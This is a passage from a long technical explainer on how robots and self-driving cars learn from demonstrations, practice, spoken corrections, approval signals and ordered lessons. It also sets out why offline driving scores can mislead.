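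The final success rate was above 90% on every task except varied laundry. Box assembly got slower after the first round and improved only after the second, so results from a single round can be misleading. The company's summary reports a bigger gain for espresso, where the success rate more than doubled. Doubling to above 90% would mean that failures fell by more than a factor of five, so the summary and the paper probably use different baselines.

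Amin and colleagues also used RECAP to remove one fault, folding a shirt with its collar face down. After two rounds of 600 attempts, the robot succeeded 97% of the time. They attribute this entirely to reinforcement learning without corrections, but their appendix lists 658 correction episodes for the same experiment, so it is unclear how much people helped.

The company ran all these tests itself. A peer-reviewed version, *π*₀.₆* (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2026), repeats the main claims. While the robots practised, people still had to score the attempts, step in and reset the scene.

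### Other groups' results in 2026

*Learning while Deploying* (2026) probably reports the strongest result from another group. Sixteen two-armed robots shared their experience of eight real tasks, including restocking groceries and jobs that take three to five minutes. A single policy learned from the robots' own attempts and from human takeovers, and it reached an average success rate of 95%. Training one policy for all eight tasks is harder than training a specialist for each. Performance improved most on the longest tasks. However, here too the researchers tested their own system.

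In *Achieve What You Imagined* (2026), the model succeeded in 43.4% of trials on four real tasks after supervised training and 75.1% after reinforcement learning. π0.5 succeeded in 61.4%. Part of the feedback for reinforcement learning came from a model that predicts what the cameras will show.

Corrections can still work better when data are scarce. *SimPT* (2026) compares several methods on seven simulated tasks. Supervised training alone succeeded in 67.3% of trials, RECAP in 76.5% and human-gated DAgger's training method in 82.1%. With a cruder way of collecting data, RECAP dropped to 66.6%, slightly below supervised training, while the DAgger method lost only about two points. The researchers suggest that RECAP's value function overfits when it has few attempts to learn from, which makes its labels unreliable. A policy that copies corrections directly avoids this problem because it doesn't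 need a value function.

*Mulligan* (2026) also found that RECAP did worse in every comparison than another method that learns from human help. But RECAP's developers had more attempts to work with, and outsiders may not have reproduced their method exactly. *RePO-VLA* (2026) reports using an open-source reproduction because RECAP's official code was not available at the time of submission.

Better tools can reduce the need for supervision. On five real tasks, the system in *UniIntervene* (2026) needed 57% fewer human interventions than HiL-SERL, an earlier method that combines corrections with reinforcement learning, and raised average success by 8.6%.

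### Sutton's robot kindergarten

In all these systems, practice starts from a policy that people have already taught. Richard Sutton, who shared the 2024 Turing Award for his work on reinforcement learning, wants robots to learn from their own experience for as long as they are in use. On 1 September 2026, his research group, Openmind, and the touch-sensor maker Tashan Technology opened a "robot kindergarten" in Beijing's Shijingshan district, which also has the largest of China's recording centres.

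Openmind's Kris De Asis says in China Economic Net's *Turing laureate Sutton, Chinese sensor maker open robot 'kindergarten' in Beijing* (2026) that most robots learn from demonstrations, remote control or simulation, then stop learning once engineers load the finished policy. He gives the example of a factory arm whose joints loosen with wear. An engineer has to repair the arm, but a robot that kept learning could find a new way to do the job with loose joints.

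The Beijing "robot kindergarten" is at an early stage. According to People's Daily Online's *'Robot kindergarten' opens in Beijing* (2026), the first phase aims to keep the robots running longer, reduce damage and have them charge themselves. During a media tour, operators steered about ten robots by remote control. Zhang (2026), in *‘Robot kindergarten’ opens in Beijing, exploring self-learning beyond human-led training*, describes robots there repeating movements and adjusting them after collisions. The clearest reported result comes from De Asis, who says a small spider-like robot learned to walk forward in "maybe 40 minutes" with no prior training. He calls this a very specific case and says it isn't clear how long a more capable robot would need to learn general skills.

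### Slow, unsafe and in need of a score

People who prefer to start from demonstrations argue that trial and error from scratch takes too long. Celemin, Pérez-Dattari and colleagues (2022), in *Interactive Imitation Learning in Robotics*, say that learning from human feedback takes less data than reinforcement learning because the feedback points the robot directly towards better behaviour that it would otherwise have to discover. De Asis accepts that his approach is slower but thinks it will be worthwhile in the long term. A baby takes years to master grasping, and a robot could take as long because engineers can copy what it learns to other machines.

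Safety is a more immediate problem. *BEE* calls free exploration far too costly on real robots. De Asis also sees hardware as the bottleneck, because a robot that breaks after a few falls can't learn from them. "If it can't make a mistake, then it can't learn," he says. Some of the project's first milestones involve making robots sturdy enough to survive falls and programming protective reflexes triggered by touch and temperature sensors. A sturdier robot could still break objects around it, such as wine glasses in a kitchen.

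The need for a reward seems the hardest objection to answer. The spider-like robot earned reward only for moving forward, which is easy to measure. Housework is harder to score, and a robot with no demonstrations must learn from the score everything they would have shown, including to put mugs in upright and not to throw them. RECAP also needs a score, but its robots start with roughly the right movements and need the score only to improve them.

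The results so far favour demonstrations followed by practice for the tasks that companies want done now. They also support part of Sutton's view, because the T-shirt robots got faster from experience alone. But none of these experiments included a robot trained without demonstrations on the same task with a comparable amount of practice, so they can't show whether starting from human examples limits what a robot eventually learns.

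A fair test would use identical robots on the same chores, with some starting from demonstrations and others from nothing. It would count all the human work, including scoring, resetting and repairs, and would continue until both groups stopped improving. If the robots that started from nothing overtook the others, the demonstrations would have been holding the others back. Researchers could then loosen a joint or change the mugs to see which robots adapted with less help. They should also measure how long each new chore takes to learn, since Sutton's case would be much stronger if a robot learned its eleventh chore in a small fraction of the time it needed for its first.

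*Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026) measures how performance changes as a fleet grows to as many as 96 robots. The robots receive no further expert actions, and the practice time per robot stays fixed. This can show how far extra experience substitutes for extra teaching, but not whether the robots needed teaching in the first place.

The chores should include some that are hard to score, such as clearing only the mugs that people have finished with. The owner could score every attempt herself, but a zero for taking away fresh tea would not identify the tea as the problem, whether or not the robot had begun with demonstrations.

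## Teaching with words, feedback and ordered lessons

The owner could tell the robot, "Leave that one, I'm still drinking it," instead of giving the attempt a zero. With that sentence, the owner identifies the mug, forbids an action and gives the reason. Schoolteachers often give instructions like this, and they also put topics in order, answer questions and set tests. China's robot schools do little of this because their operators mostly record movements. Researchers have tried to build most of these methods into machines, with mixed success.

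### How a sentence changes an action

A policy that takes instructions has one more input. It gives the probability of an action a from an observation o and a sentence ℓ:

π(a | o, ℓ)

During training, each recorded moment comes with a sentence such as "put the mug in the rack", but the cloning formula doesn't force the network to use the sentence. The sentences improve its predictions only if the recordings include similar scenes where different sentences went with different actions. Otherwise the network can predict the action from the picture alone, as it mostly could in LIBERO.

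One sentence describing a thirty-second run is also too coarse for corrections such as "a bit to the left". In 2024, two research groups trained robots on descriptions of much smaller movements.

*Yell At Your Robot* (Shi, Hu and colleagues, 2024) splits the policy in two. The upper policy takes in camera images and outputs a short command, which the lower policy turns into movement. To collect training data, operators said what they were about to do and then did it by teleoperation. They pressed one foot pedal for ordinary steps and another for corrections, so the software could discard the mistakes that came just before a correction.

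When a person says "move a bit to the left" while the robot is working, that sentence replaces the upper policy's command. The software saves the sentence with the images and later trains the upper policy to give the same command in similar situations. This is DAgger with sentences in place of motor commands, so the teacher doesn't have to specify an angle for every joint.

The robot packed a bag, prepared trail mix and wiped sticky sweets off a plate. Spoken corrections raised success at the stages of these tasks by 15 to 50 percentage points. After retraining, even with nobody speaking, the robot did 15 to 45 points better than it had at first. But the lower policy doesn't change, so a spoken correction can only trigger movements that policy has already learned. Shi and colleagues note that even with a person correcting it, the robot was far from perfect.

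Belkhale, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *RT-H*, generated descriptions of the robot's movements automatically. Their software used the robot's own motion to label each moment with a phrase, such as "move arm forward and close gripper", and produced more than 2,500 phrases. The model first predicts a phrase, then an action based on the phrase, the task and the image. "Move arm left" therefore produces slightly different movements above a bowl and beside a jar.

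With 30 runs per task corrected by speech, average success on eight tasks rose from 40% to 63%. The success rate of a model without the phrases fell from 25% to 13% after the same number of teleoperated corrections. Belkhale and colleagues suspect that teleoperated corrections differ too much from the movements the policy already makes, while a spoken correction leaves the movement to the policy. The comparison covers only one round of corrections and ten trials per task, so it is weak evidence that spoken corrections work better than teleoperated ones in general.

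### Exceptions and reasons

Demonstrations rarely show a person leaving something alone on request. In *Hi Robot*, Shi, Ichter and colleagues (2025) taught a robot to handle requests such as "clean up only the trash, but not dishes". They also used two levels, with an upper vision-language model giving commands to π0 below. The upper model chooses a new command every second, or as soon as somebody speaks. The robot leaves excluded objects alone because the upper model issues no command to pick them up.

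To train the upper model, the researchers needed requests to go with their recordings. They showed another model a recorded moment and had it invent a request that could have led to the operator's action. If the operator picked up a chocolate bar, for example, the request might be "Can you get me something sweet?" One recording can be paired with many different requests this way.

They tested the system on clearing tables, making sandwiches and fetching groceries, with 20 trials per task and an evaluator who did not know which system was running. When told "that's not trash", the robot put a bowl back down. π0 on its own did not react to remarks during the task. A version trained without the invented requests also ignored such remarks, and it put pickles in a sandwich after the customer had said not to. When an expert chose the short commands, π0 carried them out almost flawlessly, so most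 of the remaining failures came from choosing the wrong command.

The paper opens with an example similar to the owner's problem, a request to take away people's dishes only "if they are done eating". Even if the robot interprets the request correctly, it can still fail because it has to determine from its camera images whether someone has finished.

By giving a reason, a user can tell the robot which variables matter. *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026) describes FLEX, in which the reward is a weighted sum of features, as in Abbeel and Ng's highway experiment. A language model edits the list of features after each spoken correction, and demonstrations set the weights. When a user says, "Don't spill coffee on my laptop!", FLEX adds the distance to the laptop as a feature, widens it to cover all electronics, and drops a feature about a bowl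 that no longer matters.

The researchers compared FLEX with a method that can only add features, scoring each from 0 for the worst possible path to 1 for the best. In a simulated grid world, the add-only method scored 1.00 when the robot only needed a new feature, but 0.59 when the robot had to widen an existing one.

The user never mentioned electronics. The language model added that category based on what people usually mean. If she had said only "Stay away from my laptop", the model would have had to guess whether she was worried about the coffee or wanted the arm out of her way while she typed. People leave out what they expect the listener to know, so a short instruction works only if the listener does know it.

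### Testing whether robots follow the words

On at least one benchmark besides LIBERO, a robot can do well without using its instructions. *LangForce* (2026) reports that a model trained on images alone succeeded in 44.6% of trials across 24 simulated tasks, compared with 47.8% for the same kind of model with instructions. The test scenes were so similar to the training scenes that the images were usually enough to identify the task.

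*Seeing Is Not Reaching* (2026) separates two faults that such a test can hide. When the researchers kept a familiar scene but asked for a different object, three models, including OpenVLA-OFT, still went to the place for the scene's usual task. Other models responded to the words, but went to where the requested object had stood in training, even when something else stood there. They had learned to associate a name with a place, which works only while objects stay where they were in training.

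*Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) examines π0.5 and another leading model, GR00T N1.7. Rephrasing instructions or mentioning objects that weren't there had little effect on either model, but empty instructions and words about direction had a strong effect on both.

Park, Kim and colleagues (2026) found in *Do VLAs Really Follow Instructions?* that these models are not easy to correct, even though many corrections are about direction. They collected failed runs from five models in a simulator and had a vision-language model write a correction for each failure. They then repeated each run from the same starting point with no correction, with the correction, and with a reversed version that said, for example, "right" instead of "left". The table gives the percentage of failures that turned into successes.

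| Models | Failed runs | Plain retry | Correction | Reversed correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three general models | 390 | 28.2 | 12.8 | 11.8 |
| Two models designed to follow instructions better | 294 | 11.2 | 6.8 | 3.4 |

The plain retries used fresh random numbers inside the policy, while the corrected runs reused the old ones, so part of the retries' advantage may come from the new random numbers. The comparison between the last two columns is cleaner, and there good advice did not work clearly better than its opposite for any of the five models. The advice was mostly sound, since 44 of the 50 corrections the researchers checked by hand matched the actual failure.

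Park and colleagues suspected that the problem lay in the training data, where one sentence covers a whole run. They wrote 272,662 new sentences for the separate segments of 43,771 recordings and retrained the models on the same movements. The robots then moved in the instructed direction in about 84% of cases, compared with about 53% for models trained on the original sentences and 50% expected by chance. This helps explain why spoken corrections worked in 2024, when both groups trained on descriptions of small movements.

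Retraining still did not consistently raise the models' success rates. Park and colleagues then built tasks that required information found only in the instruction. In one, a barrier hidden from the cameras blocked one side of a carrot, and the instruction gave the open side. Every model that moved the carrot did so by passing over the barrier. When the instruction specified which end of the carrot to hold, the retrained models did no better than chance. Most of the new sentences described directions, and few mentioned the sides or ends of objects. Instructions seem to have the same coverage problem as images, at least for the one simulated arm and the short tasks in this experiment.

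### Correcting the robot from outside the policy

Kwon, Ortega-Kral and colleagues (2026), in *What Can One Sentence Fix?*, avoid the problem by not passing the correction to the policy. A person watches a failure and writes something like "move down more in 1 to 2 seconds". A language model converts this into a direction, a size and a time window, and the software adds a small push to the policy's own action:

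corrected action = a + δ

The push δ can only repair a movement towards the right target that goes too far, stops short or is too weak. The researchers found that fewer than a quarter of the failures of OpenVLA-OFT and π0.5 on unfamiliar simulated instructions were of this kind. In about half of the failures, the policy misunderstood a phrase about position, for instance by taking "the middle bowl" to mean the one in the middle of the image. In most of the rest, it picked the wrong object.

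The most convincing results come from a real robot arm. After the researchers moved the arm's base, π0.5 succeeded in 10 of 30 attempts to pick up and place a familiar object, in each of two conditions. With one written correction for each failing run of ten trials, it succeeded in all 30. With a new object, corrections raised the number of successes from 2 to 24 of 30. It never succeeded at folding a shirt or stacking boxes, with or without a correction. In simulation, retries with corrections succeeded after 65 of 139 failures on familiar tasks and 33 of 328 on unfamiliar ones, but the researchers did not test retries without corrections, which might also have succeeded in some of those cases.

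An AI model that watched the same videos and wrote the same kind of correction fixed none of the simulated failures in up to ten attempts. Kwon and colleagues conclude that the person contributed a sense of how large the miss was and when it happened. They used simple prompts, so better prompting might narrow the gap.

A fixed push can also spoil runs that would have succeeded. In a task with a microwave, one correction rescued five of nine failures but ruined eight of 41 successes. The policy doesn't learn from the push, so moving the base again would require new sentences. *From Local Corrections to Generalized Skills* (2026) aims to make corrections last by turning them into general skills and adding them to the library the robot chooses from. *Learning What to Say to Your VLA* (2026) keeps the robot's policy fixed and trains a second policy to find wording that works, and to keep the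 original instruction in unfamiliar situations.

### Learning a task from conversation

In all this work, the robot already has some idea of the task. In *Interactive Task Learning*, Laird, Gluck and colleagues (2017) named a more ambitious project, in which a machine learns the definition of a task by talking with an instructor while attempting the task. The definition includes what counts as finished and which moves are allowed.

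An early example was Instructo-Soar (1993). *Flexibly Instructable Agents* describes how it learned new procedures from a dialogue and extended them to new situations. A later system, Rosie, controlled a robot arm that moved foam blocks. In *Towards an Indexical Model of Situated Language Comprehension for Cognitive Agents* (2016), its table had places named "pantry", "garbage", "table" and "stove", and a block counted as cooked if it was put on the stove while the stove was on. According to *The Learning Problem in Situated Interactive Task Learning*, Rosie started a new exchange whenever it met an unknown word for something such as a colour, a spatial relation or an action, and the instructor could use the word freely afterwards.

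*A Demonstration of Interactive Task Learning* (Kirk, Mininger and Laird) describes a tabletop robot that learned puzzles and games through instruction, including tic-tac-toe and the Tower of Hanoi, where players move discs between pegs. These games suit teaching by words because they depend on prohibitions. Fifty recordings of the Tower of Hanoi would contain only legal moves, and a learner could not tell whether the player avoided putting a large disc on a small one by rule or by choice, but a teacher can state the rule in one sentence.

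Rosie could learn from so few sentences because engineers had already given it ways to sense colour, shape and size, and a set of basic movements. Teaching such a system the word "fragile" would be hard, because nothing it senses corresponds to fragility. Rosie also asked only about words it did not know, so it would not have queried a familiar word that its instructor used in an unusual sense. *Interactive Learning of Hierarchical Tasks from Dialog with GPT* (2023) uses a language model to interpret the instructor's words, which allows much freer conversation but doesn't give the robot new senses.

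### Learning from approval

A teacher who can't put instructions into words can still watch the machine act and signal approval or disapproval. TAMER, which Bradley Knox and Peter Stone introduced in 2009, learns from these signals. For each situation s and action a, it learns to predict the teacher's signal, written H(s, a), and it picks the action with the highest prediction.

Ordinary reinforcement learning would add up all the approval it expects in the future, which can lead the robot never to finish a job. Suppose the owner gives one point when the robot picks up a mug, one when it racks the mug, and nothing when it puts the mug back on the table. If each later step counts for 0.9 of the one before, picking up the mug and racking it is worth 1 + 0.9 = 1.9 points. Picking it up and putting it down forever is worth 1/(1 − 0.9²), or about 5.3. TAMER chooses each action using only the approval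 predicted for that action, because the person has already considered the consequences when giving feedback. With the mug in the gripper, the predicted approval is 1 for racking it and 0 for putting it down, so the robot racks it.

TAMER treats approval as a rating of what the machine has just done. Andrea Thomaz and Cynthia Breazeal found that people also use praise to guide what comes next. In their study, people taught a simulated character to bake a cake by giving it positive or negative scores, which they could attach to particular objects. Some teachers rewarded an object the character had not yet used, as a hint to use it. An algorithm that treats this hint as a rating will reinforce whatever the character did last, such as turning to face the wrong shelf. The remedy is to give teachers a separate way to indicate what they want done next.

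Breazeal's group at MIT had been working on this kind of teaching with Leonardo, a furry robot about 75 centimetres tall, with some sixty motors for its face and body. They called the approach *tutelage*. The person and the robot take turns, and the robot uses expressions and gestures to show what it has and hasn't understood. If it looks puzzled, the teacher knows which part to go over again before the robot makes a mistake.

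In one task, a teacher wanted Leonardo to build a sailboat from virtual blocks, using only red and blue ones. When the robot reached for a green block, the teacher pulled it away and moved red and blue blocks closer. Leonardo's software treated these moves as information about which blocks to use. A recording of a finished red and blue boat would not have shown whether green was forbidden or just not needed.

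The group also programmed Leonardo to keep track of what a person could know. In a staged scene, somebody moved a person's snack from a locked box to another box while he was away. When he came back and tried to open the old box, Leonardo opened the one that now held his snack. The robot had to infer his goal from an action that could not achieve it. If it had copied the action, it would have learned to try to open the wrong box. But these scenes were small and carefully arranged, and a kitchen contains many more things that a person might or might not know about.

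### Two examples instead of hundreds

A good teacher also chooses her examples. *Machine teaching* is the study of how few examples a pupil needs when the teacher picks them. Suppose the owner wants the robot to clear a mug only if its fullness is below 0.2, on a scale from 0 (empty) to 1 (full). The robot knows that a single fullness threshold separates the mugs to clear from the mugs to leave, but not where it is. It has located the threshold to within 0.01 once it has seen one mug to clear and one to leave whose fullness differs by no more than 0.01.

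If the owner fills n mugs at random, the closest example on each side is on average about 1/n from the boundary, so the gap is about 2/n. It takes around 200 mugs for the average gap to be 0.01. To be 95% sure of a gap that small, the robot needs the n for which

e^(−0.01n) (1 + 0.01n) = 0.05

or about 470 mugs.

A robot that picks its own questions can ask first about a half-full mug, then a quarter-full one, and so on. Each answer halves the range where the boundary could be, so seven questions narrow it to 1/2⁷, or about 0.008. A teacher who knows the boundary needs only two mugs, one filled to 0.195 ("take it") and one to 0.205 ("leave it").

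These differences grow as the required precision increases. To get within 0.0001, the robot needs about 20,000 random mugs or 14 questions, but still only two chosen examples. Ordinary demonstrations may be even less informative than random ones. If all fifty mugs in the owner's recordings were empty, she could record fifty more empty ones without showing the robot where the boundary is.

Letting the teacher choose the examples also helps when a rule depends on several variables. Suppose the robot should leave a mug only if ten quantities, such as fullness and warmth, are each above their own threshold. The teacher can show one mug that is just above all ten thresholds, then ten more that each fall just below a different one. These 11 examples replace the 70 questions a robot would need if it searched for each threshold in turn. They are also far fewer than the millions of combinations that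 ten variables can form, but the robot has to know in advance which ten variables to consider and how they combine.

### Putting lessons in order

The order of those 11 mugs makes no difference, and the same is usually true in behaviour cloning, because the training software shuffles the recordings. Order matters when the robot can't attempt one lesson until it has learned another. Training a network on easier examples first is called *curriculum learning*, a term Yoshua Bengio and colleagues popularised in 2009.

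A robot that must make twenty decisions to clear a mug, with an even chance of getting each one right, would almost never succeed by luck. A teacher could start it with the mug already in the gripper above the rack, so that only the last decision remains. The robot would then need two attempts on average to succeed. The teacher would next start it one decision earlier, and continue this way back to the first decision. If the robot remembered each right choice after one success, it would learn the whole task in about forty attempts.

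Real robots need many more attempts than that to learn each step, and somebody has to set up all twenty starting positions. The order of lessons can also make it harder for a robot to learn a bad shortcut. For example, KE:SAI's driving policy learned to interpret images before it received the car's speed.

### When the teacher is wrong

The lesson with two mugs works only if the owner knows her own boundary. Suppose she sets it at a fifth full but in practice keeps drinking until the mug is a tenth full. Her two examples would teach the robot a precise but wrong rule, and it would take her tea away before she had finished. The robot would have learned the right boundary from a few hundred recordings of what she actually does.

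The teacher also has to know how her pupil learns. If the mug she fills to 0.195 is white and the other is blue, a neural network may learn to leave blue mugs alone. A human pupil would probably ignore the colour, because they would guess from the two levels what the lesson was about.

Even a correct rule covers only the variables its author thought of. A robot told to "leave any mug that is at least a fifth full" would leave yesterday's cold coffee on the table indefinitely, and could pour out a mug holding the last spoonful of a child's medicine. The owner could add an exception for each case, but only after she had thought of it or the robot had got it wrong.

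She might test the robot before trusting it. If it handles 100 mugs without a mistake, she can be about 95% confident that its error rate is below 3%, because a robot that erred 3% of the time would have a 0.97¹⁰⁰ chance of passing, or just under 5%. But that figure applies only to mugs like the ones in the test. If none of them held medicine, a perfect score is no evidence about how the robot will handle one that does.

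## Learning to drive from recorded human driving

Unlike owners of household robots, drivers demonstrate the task every time they drive, and their cars can record it at almost no cost. According to KE:SAI, NVIDIA trained its driving model Alpamayo 1 on 80,000 hours of driving, probably selected from more than a million. Yao Maoqing's estimate of the world's usable recordings of physical interaction is less than a million hours.

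### From a drive to a training example

A recording car has to store what the driver could see and what she did. *End to End Learning for Self-Driving Cars* (Bojarski, Del Testa and colleagues, 2016) describes how the chipmaker NVIDIA did this for DAVE-2, an experimental steering system. NVIDIA mounted three cameras behind the windscreen and read the steering angle from the car's internal data network. Time stamps matched each image with the steering at that moment. NVIDIA's later recording cars had 12 cameras, 8 radars, GPS and 3 lidars, which measure distances with laser light. To learn speed as well as steering, a policy needs recordings of the pedals or the car's speed. It also needs the route, because a picture of a crossroads doesn't show where the driver meant to go.

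Engineers then turn the log into pairs of observation and action. For DAVE-2, they kept only the stretches where the driver stayed in her lane and sampled ten images a second, since a higher rate would have added near-duplicates. They included extra images of bends so that the network would not just learn to go straight. The recorded action was 1/r, where r is the radius of the turn in metres. A straight road gives 0, and a left-hand bend with a radius of 50 metres gives −0.02.

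Newer systems usually predict a path instead of a steering angle, because the same angle can take two cars along different paths, depending on the vehicle and the slope of the road. *The NVIDIA PilotNet Experiments* (Bojarski, Chen and colleagues, 2020) describes DAVE-2's successor, which predicts a path of 100 points a metre apart. Software can work out the driver's path from the logged speed, motion sensor and GPS data, so the correct answer for each moment is the path the driver took next.

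### ALVINN's five-minute driving lesson

Pomerleau (1988) trained the first version of ALVINN, the Carnegie Mellon network that steered a van, on simulated images of roads rather than on examples from a human driver. A computer took about six hours to generate 1,200 images, and training took another 45 minutes. The network could then steer the van along a 400-metre path through woods at 3.5 miles an hour, but it had trouble when a bend was sharper than those in the images.

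By 1991, the network was learning from a human driver instead. Pomerleau describes the method in *Efficient Training of Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation*. Software shrank the camera image to 30 by 32 pixels, which gave 960 inputs. These fed into 5 hidden units, which fed into 30 steering outputs ranging from sharp left to sharp right. The network had about 5,000 connections.

The training target was a small hill of numbers centred on the driver's steering direction:

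x = exp(−d²/10)

where d is an output's distance from that direction, counted in outputs. If the direction fell halfway between two outputs, both had a target of 0.98, the next ones out 0.80, and the ones after that 0.54. A slight change in the road therefore changed the targets only slightly, which made them easier to learn. To steer, the software found the highest output and took the centre of the hill around it. This also avoids some of the averaging problem, because if drivers were split between two routes, the network would learn two low hills and the software would pick one.

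Pomerleau saw two problems with training a network on a person's driving. A good driver stays in the middle of the road, so she never shows the network how to return there after drifting. A long straight stretch also produces hundreds of similar images, and a network that trains on them as they arrive can forget what it has learned about bends.

The software created examples of recovery by shifting each image seven steps to the left and seven to the right, in steps of 25 centimetres. It moved nearby parts of the road further than distant ones to keep the perspective right. It then adjusted the recorded steering to suit each new position. One image from the middle of the road became 15 examples, up to 1.75 metres off course.

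To keep the examples varied, the software stored 200 scenes and replaced 15 of them each time a new image came in. Ten were the scenes with the lowest error, which the network already handled well. The software chose the other five at random, because the network could never learn to predict moments when the driver had steered badly, and these would otherwise have built up in the collection.

The network learned to steer after about fifty rounds of training, which took five minutes while the driver covered roughly a third of a mile. It then drove on parts of the road that were not in its training data, at up to 20 miles an hour, the van's top speed. Its hidden units responded to the painted lines on a two-lane highway and to the road edges on single-lane roads, although nobody had programmed it to detect either. But Pomerleau trained a separate network for each kind of road, and the runs ended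 within half a mile, at the end of the road or a difficult junction.

### DAVE-2 and the leaning poles

DAVE-2 applied much the same method to 72 hours of driving, with a network of about 250,000 weights. The two outer cameras supplied real off-centre views, and software generated further shifts and rotations. Each altered image came with the steering that would bring the car back on course within two seconds. The rotations were essential. When the team tested an early network on a small wheeled robot, the robot drifted off a cycle path after a few tens of metres because the network had learned to correct its position but not its heading.

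On a typical drive in New Jersey, DAVE-2 steered for about 98% of the time, not counting lane changes and turns on to other roads. If each human takeover lasts six seconds, as Bojarski and colleagues assumed in their simulator tests, that means one takeover every five minutes. The car also drove ten miles of the Garden State Parkway without a takeover. By 2020, Bojarski and colleagues reported that PilotNet averaged about 500 kilometres between takeovers on highways, up from about 10 in its early days.

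The altered images can also cause the network to learn the wrong cue. The software treats the ground as flat, so poles, trees and other cars appear to lean, and how far they lean depends on how far the software has shifted the image. A network could learn to steer by this lean instead of by the road, but the lean is absent in real driving. The engineers therefore picked at random which camera's image to alter, so that the same lean no longer always matched the same steering correction.

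PilotNet also depended on the conditions in its recordings. Before a demonstration in Las Vegas in January 2017, the team trained it on the course in rainy weather. It drove worse when the sun came out, and when the fences and banners around the track changed, it failed to stay in its lane. New recordings made on the spot fixed both problems.

### ChauffeurNet and imagined accidents

Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, tried imitation on a larger scale. *ChauffeurNet* (Bansal, Krizhevsky and Ogale, 2018) trained a network on about 60 days' worth of driving by expert drivers. A separate system gave the network a drawing of the scene from above, so it did not have to interpret camera images. The drawing showed the lanes, traffic lights, speed limit and route, with a box for every vehicle and pedestrian.

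Trained by plain imitation alone, the network could follow lanes and stop at red lights, but it still got stuck behind parked cars or hit them. Waymo's *Learning to Drive* points out that nobody wants expert drivers to climb kerbs or nearly crash just to show a network how to recover.

Bansal and colleagues created such situations artificially. They took a recorded path, kept its two ends, moved the middle by up to half a metre in each direction and turned the car by up to 60 degrees. Then they fitted a smooth curve through the new point. Some of the new paths ran into other cars or off the road, which let training penalise these outcomes. The collision penalty was

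average over the map of B(x, y) × O(x, y)

where B is the predicted chance that the car will occupy a spot, and O is 1 if something else is there and 0 if not. A similar penalty covered leaving the road. For a random half of the examples, training ignored the driver's path altogether and used only the penalties and some related tasks, such as predicting where other vehicles would go.

The researchers tested several versions in simulation, with 20 variations of each situation. When the car started off-centre before a bend, the full version always recovered, while plain imitation never did. The full version hit a parked car in 10% of trials, compared with about half for the others. Behind a slow car, however, the full version twice tried to overtake too aggressively and grazed the edge of the road, and a version that simply gave imitation less weight did better.

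The full version also drove a real minivan on a private test track. It had learned both from the recorded driving and from a penalty for collisions that engineers added to its training. Even so, Bansal and colleagues did not consider it fully competitive with conventional planning software.

### Why a better score can mean worse driving

*ChauffeurNet* also shows that testing a system against recorded driving can be misleading. On 10,000 fresh examples, plain imitation predicted the experts' paths more accurately than the full version, even though the full version drove far better. This was an *open-loop* test, which compares predictions with a recording without using them to move the car. In a *closed-loop* test, the policy drives the car and has to respond to the results of its own actions.

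Part of the explanation is that an average error doesn't show whether the errors cancel out. Suppose a car travels at 20 metres a second on a straight road, and its policy makes ten steering errors a second, each equivalent to a bend with a radius of 1,600 metres. If the errors alternate between left and right, the car is about 5 centimetres off course after four seconds. If they all go left, it is 2 metres off and probably in the next lane, but the open-loop score is the same.

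The score also doesn't depend on what is around the car. *Scalable Offline Metrics for Autonomous Driving* (Aich, Kulkarni and Ohn-Bar, 2025) gives the example of merging into the left or right lane of a motorway. The two predictions can have the same error even when one lane is empty and the other has a car in it.

In *On Offline Evaluation of Vision-based Driving Models*, Codevilla, López and colleagues (2018) measured how misleading the scores are. They trained 45 models for CARLA, a widely used driving simulator, saved each one at several stages of training, and tested the saved versions both on recordings and by letting them drive in an unfamiliar town. Among the half that scored best on the recordings, the correlation between mean squared error and successful trips was only 0.39, on a scale where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one. Two models had similar prediction errors,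 but one completed most of its trips and the other crashed on every one. A brief but large error in a bend can cause a crash while hardly changing the average error.

Adding images from two sideways-facing cameras to the test raised the correlation to 0.77, presumably because these images resemble the view from a car that has gone off course. Changing the measure to the share of predictions with a large error relative to the correct steering angle helped less, giving a correlation of 0.64.

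Aich and colleagues later tested more towns and more kinds of driving error and found an even weaker correlation. To strengthen it, they ran the network several times with random parts switched off and gave more weight to moments when its outputs differed. This improved the correlation by over 13% compared with earlier measures, but the new measure still can't replace testing the policy by letting it drive.

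Closed-loop tests have their own weaknesses. Road tests are slow, risky and hard to repeat. NVIDIA's simulator altered recorded video to match the car's new position, but it had to put the car back in the lane once the car was more than a metre off. In CARLA, a car can go anywhere and other traffic can react to it, but the streets are computer-generated.

### More hours of the same town

In *Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving* (Codevilla, López and colleagues, 2019), some of the same researchers used CARLA to test how far cloning can go. The demonstrator was an expert program with exact data from the simulator. It never broke the rules or crashed, so human error can't explain the cloned models' failures. The table shows the percentage of trips that the researchers' best model completed without a serious collision.

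| Traffic | Familiar town and weather | New town and weather |
|---|---|---|
| None | 97 | 90 |
| Regular | 83 | 56 |
| Dense | 42 | 24 |

An unfamiliar town alone made the models drive only slightly worse, but other road users made them drive much worse. In most conditions, including dense traffic, models trained on 10 hours of demonstrations did better than those trained on 100. Cars trained on more data also failed more trips by standing still, a form of the copycat problem. The models reacted better to cars of common types and colours than to unusual ones.

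Chance also affected how the models drove. Of two models that differed only in the random numbers used in training, one braked too little and often hit other cars, and the other kept stopping for no reason.

The finding about extra hours comes from a very repetitive dataset. The training town had 2.9 kilometres of road, so 100 hours of driving at the program's top speed of 35 kilometres an hour could cover every stretch about 1,200 times. Recordings from a fleet of customers' cars would be much less repetitive, though most would still show uneventful driving.

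### Two open projects from 2026

*Imitation Learning for Autonomous Driving in CARLA* (Kieto, September 2026) describes an attempt to plan in advance what driving the recordings would cover. The project began with about seven minutes of manual driving, which was enough for a policy to follow the road, but about one run in ten ended in a collision. Later, software went through the possible starting points in two towns, listed the turns allowed at the next junction, and recorded the simulator's autopilot making them. It kept each recording only after checking which way the autopilot had gone.

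The final policy learned from 448 of these recordings, about 3.3 hours in total. Kieto reports that the policy drove for hours without a collision and also drove in a town it had not trained on. These are the author's observations rather than logged results, and there was no other traffic. The policy also received points along the lane from the simulator's map, which may account for much of its success.

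The project changed the amount of data, the demonstrator and the coverage all at once, so it can't show how much the coverage helped. Coverage also proved hard to control. The project deliberately recorded left turns, right turns and straight runs, but 89% of the training examples showed the car going straight, because a turn takes up only a few seconds of a thirty-second recording.

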